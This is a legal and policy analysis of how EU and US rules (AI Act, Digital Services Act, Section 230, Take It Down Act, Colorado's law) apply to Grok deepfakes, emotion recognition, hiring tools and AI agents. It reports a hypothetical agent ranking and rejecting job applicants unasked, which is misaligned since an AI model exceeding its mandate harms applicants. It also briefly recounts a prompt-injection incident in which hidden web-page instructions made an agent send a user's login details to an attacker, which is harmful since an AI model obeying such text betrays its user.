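X might instead argue that xAI, a separate company, is the user who posts through Grok's account. That argument would be hard to sustain because the companies have common owners and X built the chatbot into its own reply function, which is far from the neutral role that the Court of Justice required of eBay.

The integration may also fill the gap that the AI Act leaves when a private person posts a deepfake on an ordinary social network. If Grok posts the picture, the company that runs the bot could plausibly count as a deployer, and would then have to label it. The company would presumably reply that the user controls each request.

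AI Forensics identifies a larger gap between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. It considers Grok on X to be covered by the Digital Services Act, but not Grok's own website and apps. xAI could therefore remove a function from X and keep offering it on those other services. Vergnolle's argument about related systems might bring some of this activity under X's duties. The AI Act also reaches xAI through the code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, which commits it to identifying risks that include non-consensual intimate images.

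Since 2 December, the AI Act's ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes has also applied to Grok wherever people use it. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed this new rule or should have enforced existing ones more vigorously. Existing law may well have been enough for Grok on X. But the Digital Services Act offers much less protection against a private app with no social network, so the ban covers harm that better enforcement might not have addressed.

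### Section 230 and generated content

US law draws a similar line between carrying content and making it. Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not apply if the service is itself responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A social network can therefore be immune for some posts and not others. Courts generally ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

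A federal judge in California issued two rulings on 24 March 2026 that show how this applies to AI. Both cases concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the reasoning.

| | *Bouck v. Meta* | *Suddeth v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiffs said Meta did | Its AI tool wrote text and made images for the ads | Its algorithms showed the ads to more people |
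| Does Section 230 protect Meta? | Not at this stage | Yes |
| Reason | The new language was Meta's creation, even if scammers inspired it | The scammers made the content, and Meta's tools were neutral |
| Outcome | Dismissed in June under federal securities law | Dismissed in March |

The judge in *Bouck* dismissed the case in June because of the same argument that had succeeded for the plaintiffs in March, that Meta helped write the ads. The judge reasoned that if Meta did so, the case was about Meta's own false statements to investors, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July. The statute would not bar a claim that has nothing to do with securities.

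The ruling on Section 230 has limits too. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the US law firm Katten, stresses that the judge accepted the allegations as true and made no findings of fact, and that the ruling does not bind other courts.

Companies have a case for extending immunity to content their AI generates. A generator produces content only on request, and the user usually decides what it should show. Search engines have long rearranged other people's words into snippets without losing immunity, and a language model's summary could be seen as an extension of that practice. A company that could be sued over any of several billion answers might also refuse many lawful requests or not offer the product at all.

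The wording of Section 230 weighs against protecting AI companies for what their models write. It protects a service from liability for what *another* person provided, and a model that writes a new sentence has at least partly created it. If the law treated the user as the only author, someone who asked an innocent question and received a defamatory answer would count as the source of the defamation. The companies are also the only ones who can decide how to train the model and which requests it refuses. The practical concern is a reason for Congress to write a limited protection for AI companies, but it is weak evidence that Congress wrote one in 1996.

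Section 230 immunity might best depend on what the model added. A model that quotes a defamatory article word for word adds little, but one that invents a criminal conviction creates the defamatory claim itself. Goldman's blog suggests reading *Bouck* in roughly this way, with immunity for text that a model reproduces but not for text it creates.

On that approach, the case for immunity is weaker for Grok than it was for Meta in *Bouck*. The scammers in *Bouck* already had a fraudulent message, which Meta's tool elaborated. In the Grok cases, the photo was lawful and the model added the sexual content. The user requested the resulting image but did not supply it. X would have a stronger claim to immunity if someone made an image in Grok's private app and then uploaded it to X, because X would then be hosting content a user provided. That claim would not extend to xAI, which had made the image.

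Several lawsuits may test this. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, says Section 230 may be an issue. A woman suing as Jane Doe calls Grok a "product" in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January. The same approach helped Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI survive. In late September, a federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action that women brought over Grok's images, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

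Meanwhile, xAI has tried to place responsibility on a user. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, the first case of its kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Even if xAI wins, the ruling would not necessarily help it against the victims' claims, because the words "in whole or in part" allow two parties to be responsible for the same image.

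A binding answer may take years. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can use their protection. For AI companies, the decision also means that a ruling like *Bouck* may stand unreviewed while the parties litigate the rest of the case, and many will settle before an appeal.

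States have tried to act against the tools directly. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in September a judge allowed the state to enforce the ban. An appeals court has since temporarily blocked it while xAI's challenge continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2 October 2026). In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the state had argued that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" that produce such images.

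### Which services the Take It Down Act covers

The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 applies regardless of who made an image. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required "covered platforms" to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

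A website or app that serves the public is a covered platform if it primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, or if it publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The Act excludes internet access, email, and services that consist mainly of content the provider selected in advance, with any chat or comment function incidental to that content.

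| Service | Covered platform? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A social network with a built-in generator, such as X with Grok | Yes | It is primarily a forum for users' content |
| A stand-alone generator that shows images only to the user | Probably not | It has no forum |
| A stand-alone generator with a public gallery | Unclear | The gallery may not be its primary function, and its images may not count as user-generated |
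| A site that offers fake nude images as its business | Probably | It makes such images available in the regular course of business |

The removal duty applies to any qualifying image published on a covered service. If Grok turns a woman's photo into such an image in a public reply, she can therefore demand that X remove the image without showing whether the user, X or xAI created it. If the same model produces the same image in a private app, she probably cannot request its removal, and she would rarely know that it existed.

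In the gallery case, a company would want to argue that its model's pictures are not user-generated, to stay outside the Take It Down Act, and also that users provided them, to claim Section 230 immunity. These arguments are in tension, but a court could accept both because the two laws use different words. A company whose terms assign every output to its users has made the first argument harder to win.

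The Act would have done little about most of the pictures in January, even if the removal duty had been in force then. It covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so an ordinary fake bikini picture falls outside it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes. AI Forensics argues that legal definitions centred on explicit content are too narrow, citing the example of an AI image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

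A fixed deadline could still matter a great deal for the images the Act covers. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which X removed nothing in the three weeks after reports of non-consensual sexual content, but quickly removed such content after copyright complaints. This suggests that the platform could act quickly when the law gave it a strong reason to.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) contrast the 48-hour rules in the United States and Britain with the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images live on a site. Many of the others appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their name or portrait.

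Shultz and colleagues also point out that most of this material is on small, often offshore sites, which the strictest platform duties do not cover. A 48-hour rule would not help much against an operator that ignores the law. They recommend duties for the app stores, payment companies and domain registrars that such sites depend on, and automatic removal of a site from search results once authorities have seized its domain.

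### How platforms label AI content

The large platforms rely mainly on labels for AI content that is lawful but misleading. In late 2025, their published policies differed on what triggered a label and how much was left to the person posting.

| Platform | What triggers a label | Who applies it | Content from the platform's own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic content that someone meaningfully altered or generated | The uploader; YouTube can add a label itself | YouTube discloses the use of AI automatically for some tools, such as its AI backgrounds for short videos |
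| Meta | Signals of AI in the file; realistic video or audio that users must disclose | Meta when it detects a signal, otherwise the user | Meta adds visible and hidden marks to realistic images from its assistant |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, audio or video | The uploader; TikTok when it detects metadata | TikTok labels content made with its AI effects |
| X | Synthetic or manipulated media that may deceive people and lead to harm | X | The same rules as for other content |

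X's approach differs most from the others. Its labelling rule depends on deception and harm, so an obvious AI cartoon needs no label, but someone has to judge each doubtful picture. AI Forensics reports that X applies its rules regardless of how the content was made. This gives up an advantage, because X can identify Grok's pictures without any detection.

The other three policies apply based on how the content was made, at least where the result is realistic. They work well for content made with the platform's own tools and for files uploaded with their metadata intact. Otherwise they depend on uploaders to disclose how the content was made, which someone who wants to deceive viewers has no reason to do.

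Two tests in late 2025 found that platforms often failed to label AI-generated content. In October, *The Washington Post* uploaded one AI-generated video, with metadata showing its origin, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, audited 516 posts on several platforms and found that only about 30% had correct labels. The audit is the better guide to the scale of the problem because the *Post* tested only one video.

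Scott and Jahangir report that TikTok has since published its own figure of 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. They note that it is unclear whether this represents all the synthetic content on TikTok. Without that total, the figure does not show what share of synthetic content TikTok labels.

Both tests took place before the EU's marking duty applied, so uploads may now carry marks more often. A platform still has to read the mark, keep it and show viewers a label they will notice. It does not have this difficulty with pictures from its own generator, because it knows from the start that AI made them and can attach the label when it creates the post.

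## When inferences and actions bring stricter rules

Labelling a picture is a fairly light duty, but the AI Act has stricter rules for systems that infer people's feelings, sort them by face or voice, or help decide who gets a job. Depending on the case, a company may have to give notice or complete a long list of checks before sale, or it may be barred from offering the function. A general assistant can perform all of these functions without added components, so its provider may not notice that the stricter rules apply.

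### Mood in a voice and mood in a text

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one with "the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act counts such data as biometric even if it can't confirm who someone is, so software can be an emotion recognition system without identifying anyone.

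The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, interpret "emotions" in this definition broadly. A company cannot avoid the rules by claiming that its system detects only an angry "attitude". The definition excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so it does not cover a camera that detects when a driver is drowsy. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses the expression to infer an emotion.

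In the trip example, the assistant hears the user's voice and responds to their mood. Small differences in how it does this change which rules apply.

| What the assistant does | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks quietly because the user is whispering | No | It infers no emotion from the whisper |
| Hears stress in the user's voice and replies more gently | Yes, if the provider intends this | It infers an emotion from the voice |
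| Turns speech into text and responds to the words "I'm furious" | Probably not | It relies on the words, not the voice |
| Reads the same words in a typed message | No | Typed text is not biometric data |
| Infers anger from how fast the user types | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |

The Commission's examples support the second row. They include call-centre software that detects anger in a customer's voice and passes the call to a human, and a smartwatch that shows its wearer what mood they are in. The watch counts as an emotion recognition system even if nobody else sees the result, so an assistant is not exempt just because it uses the inference only to comfort its user. Under the draft, an AI companion could also be an emotion recognition system if it infers emotions from voice or video calls.

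Providers have some room to argue about what a system's "purpose" is. In older voice assistants, one program turned speech into text and the language model received only the words. A fused model processes the sound itself and may respond to tone because of its training, although nobody designed it to detect mood. Its provider could argue that the assistant's purpose is to follow spoken instructions and that any sensitivity to mood is a side effect. That argument would be hard to defend if the company advertised an assistant that senses how people feel, or instructed the model to match the user's mood.

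The draft's example for typed text is software that analyses the tone of an article, but the same reasoning covers a chat message. The result is odd for an assistant that accepts both speech and typing. The rules on emotion recognition can apply when it infers emotion from a user's shaking voice, but not from a typed message saying that the user's marriage has just ended, even though the message reveals much more.

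The Commission's reasons partly explain the difference. It doubts that AI can read emotions reliably, because people express them differently across cultures and situations. The user has at least chosen to disclose a written statement. But a model can also misread text, and a company could exploit a user's distress however it learned of it. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities apply in both cases, though they require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

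### Sorting people by face or voice

A biometric categorisation system assigns people to categories based on their biometric data. The definition excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. For systems that are covered, the legal consequences depend on the category.

| What the system infers from biometric data | Consequence |
|---|---|
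| Age or gender | Notice |
| Ethnic origin, health or genetic data | Notice and high-risk duties |
| Race, sexual orientation or sex life, union membership, and political, religious or philosophical views | Ban |

The line between the last two rows is hard to apply. The draft lists an airport camera system that sorts travellers by ethnic origin as high-risk, but inferring someone's race from the same images is illegal. A provider can hardly build a system that sorts travellers this way without ever inferring their race.

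A user might upload a photo to a general assistant and ask about the religion of the person in it. Clothes and accessories are not biometric data, so the assistant is allowed to point out that the person is wearing a cross. It must not infer a religion from their facial features if biometric categorisation is among its purposes. A fused model receives the whole picture at once, and neither the user nor the provider can easily tell which part of it led to the answer. Training the model to decline such questions is safer than trying to prove that its answer relied only on the cross.

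Age is a more common case, because companies increasingly need to know which users are children. A company that estimates age from a user's voice or face must make sure the user receives notice. If it estimates age from what the user writes about school, this duty does not apply, although the GDPR still does.

### Notice, high-risk duties or a ban

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform everyone, including children, who is exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, no later than their first exposure. Under the European Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, deployers need only disclose that the system is operating, though data protection law may require them to explain why. The notice can be a pop-up, a sign at an entrance, an icon or a spoken message. The duty also applies when the system analyses a recording later. Police are exempt when the law permits them to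 use such systems to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards.

It is not obvious who the deployer of a home voice assistant is, because someone using it privately does not count as one. In one example, the Commission describes a pop-up that tells a player, before a computer game starts, that the game records their face to capture their emotions. The player is also a private user, so the example suggests that the company running the service has to give the notice. A voice assistant's provider should probably assume that it has to do so too.

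The Commission treats all emotion recognition as high-risk unless the Act bans it. The ban covers workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and has applied since February 2025. Call-centre software may therefore infer a customer's anger if it follows the high-risk rules, but it may not infer an employee's. Both voices are on the same recording, so the company must separate them before the analysis. A spoken tutoring app that detects a pupil's frustration would probably be illegal in a school, but a family could use it at home.

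An employer that buys a general voice assistant for its staff should therefore check whether it adapts to their moods, and have that function switched off if it does. It is less clear whether the ban covers typed messages. The definition of emotion recognition excludes them, but the ban refers to inferring emotions without mentioning biometric data. An employer that scans staff emails for signs of anger would have to rely on a court reading the ban as narrowly as the definition.

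### When an assistant has no stated purpose

For decisions about people, the AI Act relies on a list of uses in Annex III. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of them. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed within each area count, though the Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

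Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must set up risk management, ensure data quality, provide for record-keeping and human oversight, and register the system. The July amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The notice duty in Article 50(3) and the bans already apply, so a voice assistant that infers its user's mood needs a notice but does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

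A general assistant often has no single intended purpose, so the European Commission's draft guidelines take into account everything the provider publishes about the system, including its instructions, terms of service, advertising and technical documents.

| How the provider presents the assistant | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| As suitable for almost any task, without mentioning high-risk uses | High-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable |
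| The terms exclude hiring decisions, but an advertisement shows a recruiter making one | High-risk |
| All the materials clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses | Not high-risk |

A provider that doesn't mention high-risk uses is therefore worse off than one that excludes them. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas reports that large model providers object to the draft because it would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk, since a general model can attempt any task. The author, who sits on an expert forum that advises the Commission on the Act, replies that classification under the draft depends on how a company presents its system, not on capability alone. Companies already train models to refuse to help with bombs, so the author thinks they can also exclude high-risk uses.

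The first part of this reply is right about the text. The comparison with bombs is less convincing, because ranking applicants closely resembles harmless tasks. A jobseeker may upload the same kind of CV and ask how well it fits a vacancy, which the draft treats as outside the high-risk category. A model would often have to infer whether the user was an employer or a jobseeker.

But the draft does not clearly require the model to refuse, so a provider could avoid the high-risk category by rewriting its documents, even if the assistant still ranks applicants for anyone who asks.

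The Commission plans to adopt the final version of its draft high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026, according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, but does not appear to have done so by early December. The final guidelines on Article 50 refer to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of emotion recognition, so that meaning is still provisional.

### Ranking forty job applicants

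Suppose a hotel manager uploads forty CVs to a general assistant and asks for the five best candidates for a receptionist job. Annex III includes systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and one of the draft's high-risk examples is a tool that produces a "top 5". Under the draft, it doesn't matter that the manager will make the final choice, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose.

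The Act exempts a system that falls within a listed use if it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Ranking candidates doesn't qualify. The exemptions also never apply to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's reliability or performance at work. The assistant profiles applicants when it decides which would make good receptionists.

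Other requests about the same vacancy have different results.

| Request to the assistant | Result under the draft, if this is the system's purpose |
|---|---|
| Put the details from the CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Arrange interviews | Exempt |
| Check an applicant's professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Write a job description from the manager's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt |
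| Decide which qualifications the job needs | High-risk |
| Score the applicants' written answers | High-risk |
| Help an applicant tailor their CV to the job | Outside the listed use |

These results are for systems that do only a single task. High-risk status applies to a whole system, unlike the exception for minor edits to pictures, which applies to each output. If one assistant organises the CVs, ranks the applicants and arranges the interviews, the Commission would assess its functions together where they jointly influence the decision. A function can still avoid high-risk status if it is genuinely separable, which is easier to show for a separate calendar program than for one model that does everything.

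How the provider presented the assistant determines who has the high-risk duties. If the provider sold it as suitable for any task, the provider would have those duties. If the provider consistently excluded hiring, the assistant was not high-risk when sold. But a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one can take on a provider's duties, so the hotel might become responsible.

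It is unclear whether typing one request is enough to change the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this rule. If it is enough, a small hotel might have to document and test a system whose model it did not train and cannot inspect. Otherwise, nobody would have the provider's duties for this ranking, although the applicants face the same risk. Neither outcome is satisfactory, but the second would make it easy for employers to avoid the rules.

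### Do the existing categories cover agents?

An agent could also rank job applicants without being asked to. Suppose the manager tells it to keep the reception desk staffed over the summer and gives it access to email and a job site. The agent might place an advertisement, rank the replies and reject most of them. The provider excluded hiring, and the manager never asked for a ranking, so it is hard to identify anyone who decided to use the system for a high-risk purpose.

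The European Commission sees no need for a separate category for agents in the AI Act. Its AI Act Service Desk explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the bans, the high-risk rules and Article 50 all apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classing it among the most capable models, whose suppliers have extra duties. The Commission calls these views preliminary. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, took a similar position in April.

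The Commission's most persuasive example concerns several agents working together. One might extract details from CVs, another score them and a third send the rejections. A company could claim that the first and third do only clerical work. Under the draft guidelines, the three count as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so the company can't avoid the rules by dividing up the tasks. This suggests that the category of "system" is flexible enough to cover many arrangements nobody had in mind in 2021.

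Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they object to three assumptions behind its duties: that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each actor has a clear role. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, and offered to deliver products in person. Anthropic later added a second agent as "CEO", and results at Anthropic's offices improved. At *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

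The example shows that an agent can do well in one office and badly in another without any obvious change to the software, so testing before sale is less informative. It is weaker evidence of a gap in the AI Act, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use and the Act was not meant to protect shopkeepers from bad pricing.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives a better example: an agent that allocates housing assistance and has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but many of these cases have no single correct answer. Tests can check the parts of the task that do, such as whether an applicant's income is below the limit, and can compare how the agent treats similar families. These tests would catch many errors, but they would not show whether the agent had struck the right balance.

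Their point about human oversight is harder to answer. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent does not recover a payment or withdraw a rejection an applicant has already read. A provider can have the agent ask for approval before such steps, which fits the Act's general oversight requirement. But the more often it asks, the less work it saves, and a manager with forty rejections to approve may stop reading them.

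Gardhouse and Oueslati also argue that the Act's list of attacks, such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, does not fit prompt injection. They describe an incident in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page sent the attacker its user's login details. This criticism seems overstated, because the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a hidden instruction could well be one. The larger problem is that the requirement to address these attacks applies only to high-risk systems, and most browsing agents are not high-risk.

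The Commission and its critics disagree less than the titles suggest. The Commission says the Act covers agents, and its critics say some of the Act's duties will not work when applied to agents. As immediate steps, Gardhouse and Oueslati propose technical high-risk system standards that explicitly address agents, and more guidance for model suppliers. Neither step requires a new legal category, though others have proposed one.

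Standards could help with testing and oversight, but they could not resolve the problem in the staffing example. The Act requires the provider to classify the system before sale, but the agent chooses its steps afterwards. Until the Commission or a court decides who is responsible when an agent's choices lead to a high-risk use, a provider that excludes hiring from the system's permitted uses should also try to stop the agent from doing it.

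### Colorado's rule on consequential decisions

Colorado's rule depends more on how people use a system than on the purpose its provider declares. The state's 2024 AI law was the first comprehensive one in the United States and, like the EU's, had a category of high-risk systems. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law no longer requires risk management programmes or impact assessments, and relies mainly on notices and rights for the people affected.

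The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people. The law covers decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

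If the hotel were in Denver, it would have to tell applicants in advance that it was using such technology. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant could correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as this was commercially reasonable. The reviewer would need the training and authority to overturn the result, and could not simply defer to the ranking.

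The law has an exemption for general chatbots. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it covers tools that nobody advertises, markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. This resembles the EU draft's treatment of providers that exclude high-risk uses. The hotel probably could not rely on the exemption, because it would intend the assistant for such a decision when it asked for a ranking. The developer would be better placed, since the law generally does not hold developers responsible for such uses if they have no actual knowledge of them.

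| | EU high-risk rules, on the draft guidelines | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| What the classification depends on | The intended purpose, before sale | Mainly the effect on an actual decision |
| Ranking freelancers | Covered | Apparently not, since the law requires a possible employer-employee relationship |
| Ranking tenants for a private flat | Not a listed use, unless it involves assessing their credit | Covered |
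| Main duties | Checks and documentation before sale | Notices, explanations and human review |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Enforcement in Colorado could still begin after the official start date. xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the state agreed not to enforce that law or a replacement until 14 days after a ruling on a motion that xAI planned to file. As of May, xAI had signalled that it would continue the case.

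EPIC, a privacy group, objects that Colorado's law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions and does not let people sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation.

For a general assistant, Colorado's test is easier to apply than the EU's, because someone can check whether the ranking affected who got an interview without working out what the provider intended. But it helps applicants only after they are rejected. If the assistant consistently marks down people with employment gaps, the EU rules give its provider a reason to discover this before the hotel uses the assistant, while Colorado mostly relies on rejected applicants to ask for a review.

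## One request tested against every rule

Ranking job applicants is a single act that can bring strict duties. Planning a trip involves ten acts, most of them harmless, and is a better test of how the rules work together. The results depend on a few facts, so suppose that:

- The traveller is a private person in the EU who speaks to a consumer assistant.
- The provider advertises that the assistant adapts to the user's mood, and excludes all other high-risk uses in its materials.
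- The assistant searches the open web but has fewer than 45 million monthly search users in the EU.
- The assistant emails the hotel clerk itself. It also makes a realistic picture of the mayor at a festival the mayor never attended, and posts it through the traveller's account on another company's social network.

### Ten acts and six rules

A dash in the table means the rule does not apply. The last column covers the Digital Services Act's duties for search engines and for services that publish users' posts.

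The chatbot duty applies to the assistant as a whole, so one notice to the traveller is enough for all ten acts. The table lists that notice once and adds another only where the assistant contacts someone else. High-risk status also applies to the whole system, but the table shows it beside the act that causes it.

| Act | Disclosure | Marking | Deepfake label | Emotion recognition | High-risk use | Platform duties |
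|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hears the user's voice and responds to their mood | Yes: the user needs a notice | Uncertain: live speech may be exempt | – | Yes: it infers mood from a voice | Yes: emotion recognition is a listed use | – |
| 2. Searches the web | – | – | – | – | – | Uncertain: it is probably a search engine |
| 3. Summarises articles | – | Yes: a summary changes the content | – | – | – | Uncertain: the summary may count as a search result |
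| 4. Translates a page | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Removes dust from a photo | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 6. Generates the picture of the mayor | – | Yes: it is a new image | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Writes code | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 8. Emails the hotel clerk | Yes: the clerk is a person | Yes: it is new text for a person | – | – | – | – |
| 9. Books a room through a web form | Uncertain: a clerk may read the form | – | – | – | – | – |
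| 10. Posts the picture | – | – | – | – | – | Yes: the network hosts the post |

The deepfake column is empty, although the picture of the mayor is clearly a deepfake. A private user has no duty to label it. The provider is probably not a deployer either, because the traveller decides what to make and where to post it, and the post appears under the traveller's name, unlike Grok's public replies.

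### What the counts show

The number of acts that each rule catches depends on how one counts.

| Method of counting | Acts under no rule | Acts under one rule | Acts under several rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite results only | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Definite and uncertain results | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Definite results, with the notice to the user counted for every act | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with high-risk status also counted for every act | 0 | 0 | 10 |

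The last two rows use the same facts about the trip and differ only in counting a duty that applies to the whole system once for each act. A campaigner could therefore cite the first row to argue that the law leaves half of what an assistant does unregulated, and a company could cite the last to argue that the law regulates everything at least twice.

A more reliable finding is that only 12 of the 60 combinations of act and rule are definite or possible matches. Only the spoken conversation and the email, in which the assistant deals directly with a person, have several definite matches. At least for an ordinary trip, rules for different functions overlap less than the length of the list might suggest.

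The number of duties an act triggers does not measure the harm it could do. No rule in the table applies to the translation, but an error that reverses the meaning of the hotel's cancellation terms could lose the traveller the price of the room. The picture could damage the mayor's reputation, but making it triggers one duty, while responding to the traveller's mood triggers at least three. Other laws, such as the GDPR and consumer law, may apply to acts with an empty row in the table.

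Most of the provider's duties in the table would exist even if nobody ever asked the assistant to plan a trip. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, and the provider must also build in disclosure and marking before putting it on the market. The counts don't show when each duty begins.

### Why one duty does not replace another

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, the duties in Article 50 are cumulative, so several rules can apply to one act. In the email to the clerk, for example, the clerk cannot see a machine-readable mark and so cannot learn from it that AI wrote the email. The clerk could learn this from a sentence at the top, but software may not recognise that sentence as a mark.

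Complying with Article 50 likewise does not exempt a system from the rest of the AI Act. Telling the traveller that the assistant infers moods does not satisfy the high-risk requirements or make the function legal where the Act bans it.

Exemptions from one set of rules do not carry over to another either. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply generally has to meet them only once its design changes significantly, but its provider must still comply with Article 50. An assistant launched before December 2027 could therefore need Article 50 notices now but avoid the high-risk requirements for some time. A provider that often replaces the underlying model may not keep this exemption for long.

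Providers also have little official technical guidance so far on how to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines. One harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October, and the rest are still in development. Following such standards creates a legal presumption that a system complies.

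In the trip example, the provider has seven of the eight definite duties, assuming it must also give the notice about emotion recognition. That seems likely when the user is a private person. The eighth duty belongs to the social network, which must deal with reports that the post is illegal. The traveller chose the picture and decided to publish it, but has no duty under any of the six rules.

The provider's duties are separate, but it can combine some of the notices. For instance, it could add the emotion recognition notice to the privacy information that data protection law already requires.

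Different authorities may supervise these duties. If the provider also made the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office supervises disclosure and marking. It supervises the emotion notice and deepfake labels only if that provider is also the deployer. National authorities supervise the duties in all other cases. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, so the hotel clerk can complain about a missing disclosure without being the assistant's customer.

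### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the request can have large legal effects, which the counts often hide. The following figures include only definite results.

| Changed fact | Acts under no rule | Acts under one rule | Acts under several rules | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | – |
| The user is a company | 5 | 2 | 3 | The post needs a label, and the mood function may be illegal |
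| The user types instead of speaking | 5 | 3 | 2 | The emotion recognition and high-risk duties disappear |
| A person reviews and sends the email | 5 | 4 | 1 | The clerk no longer has to be told about the AI |

Suppose an employee of a travel agency makes the request, and the picture of the mayor goes on the agency's account. The agency is a deployer, so it must label the post. But viewers are no more likely to believe the picture than if a private traveller had posted it. The agency may have more followers, and it has a commercial motive, but Article 50(4) depends on neither.

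Whether the agency needs a label can also depend on the date. Under the Commission's guidelines, a deepfake made before 2 August 2026 needs no label, apparently even if the agency first posts it in December. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date counts, so an article written in July needs a label if the agency publishes it in December without the required human review.

The agency's employee also speaks to an assistant that infers moods, and the AI Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the unequal power between employers and workers. An employee may find it hard to refuse a tool their employer has chosen, so here the stricter rule does reflect a greater risk.

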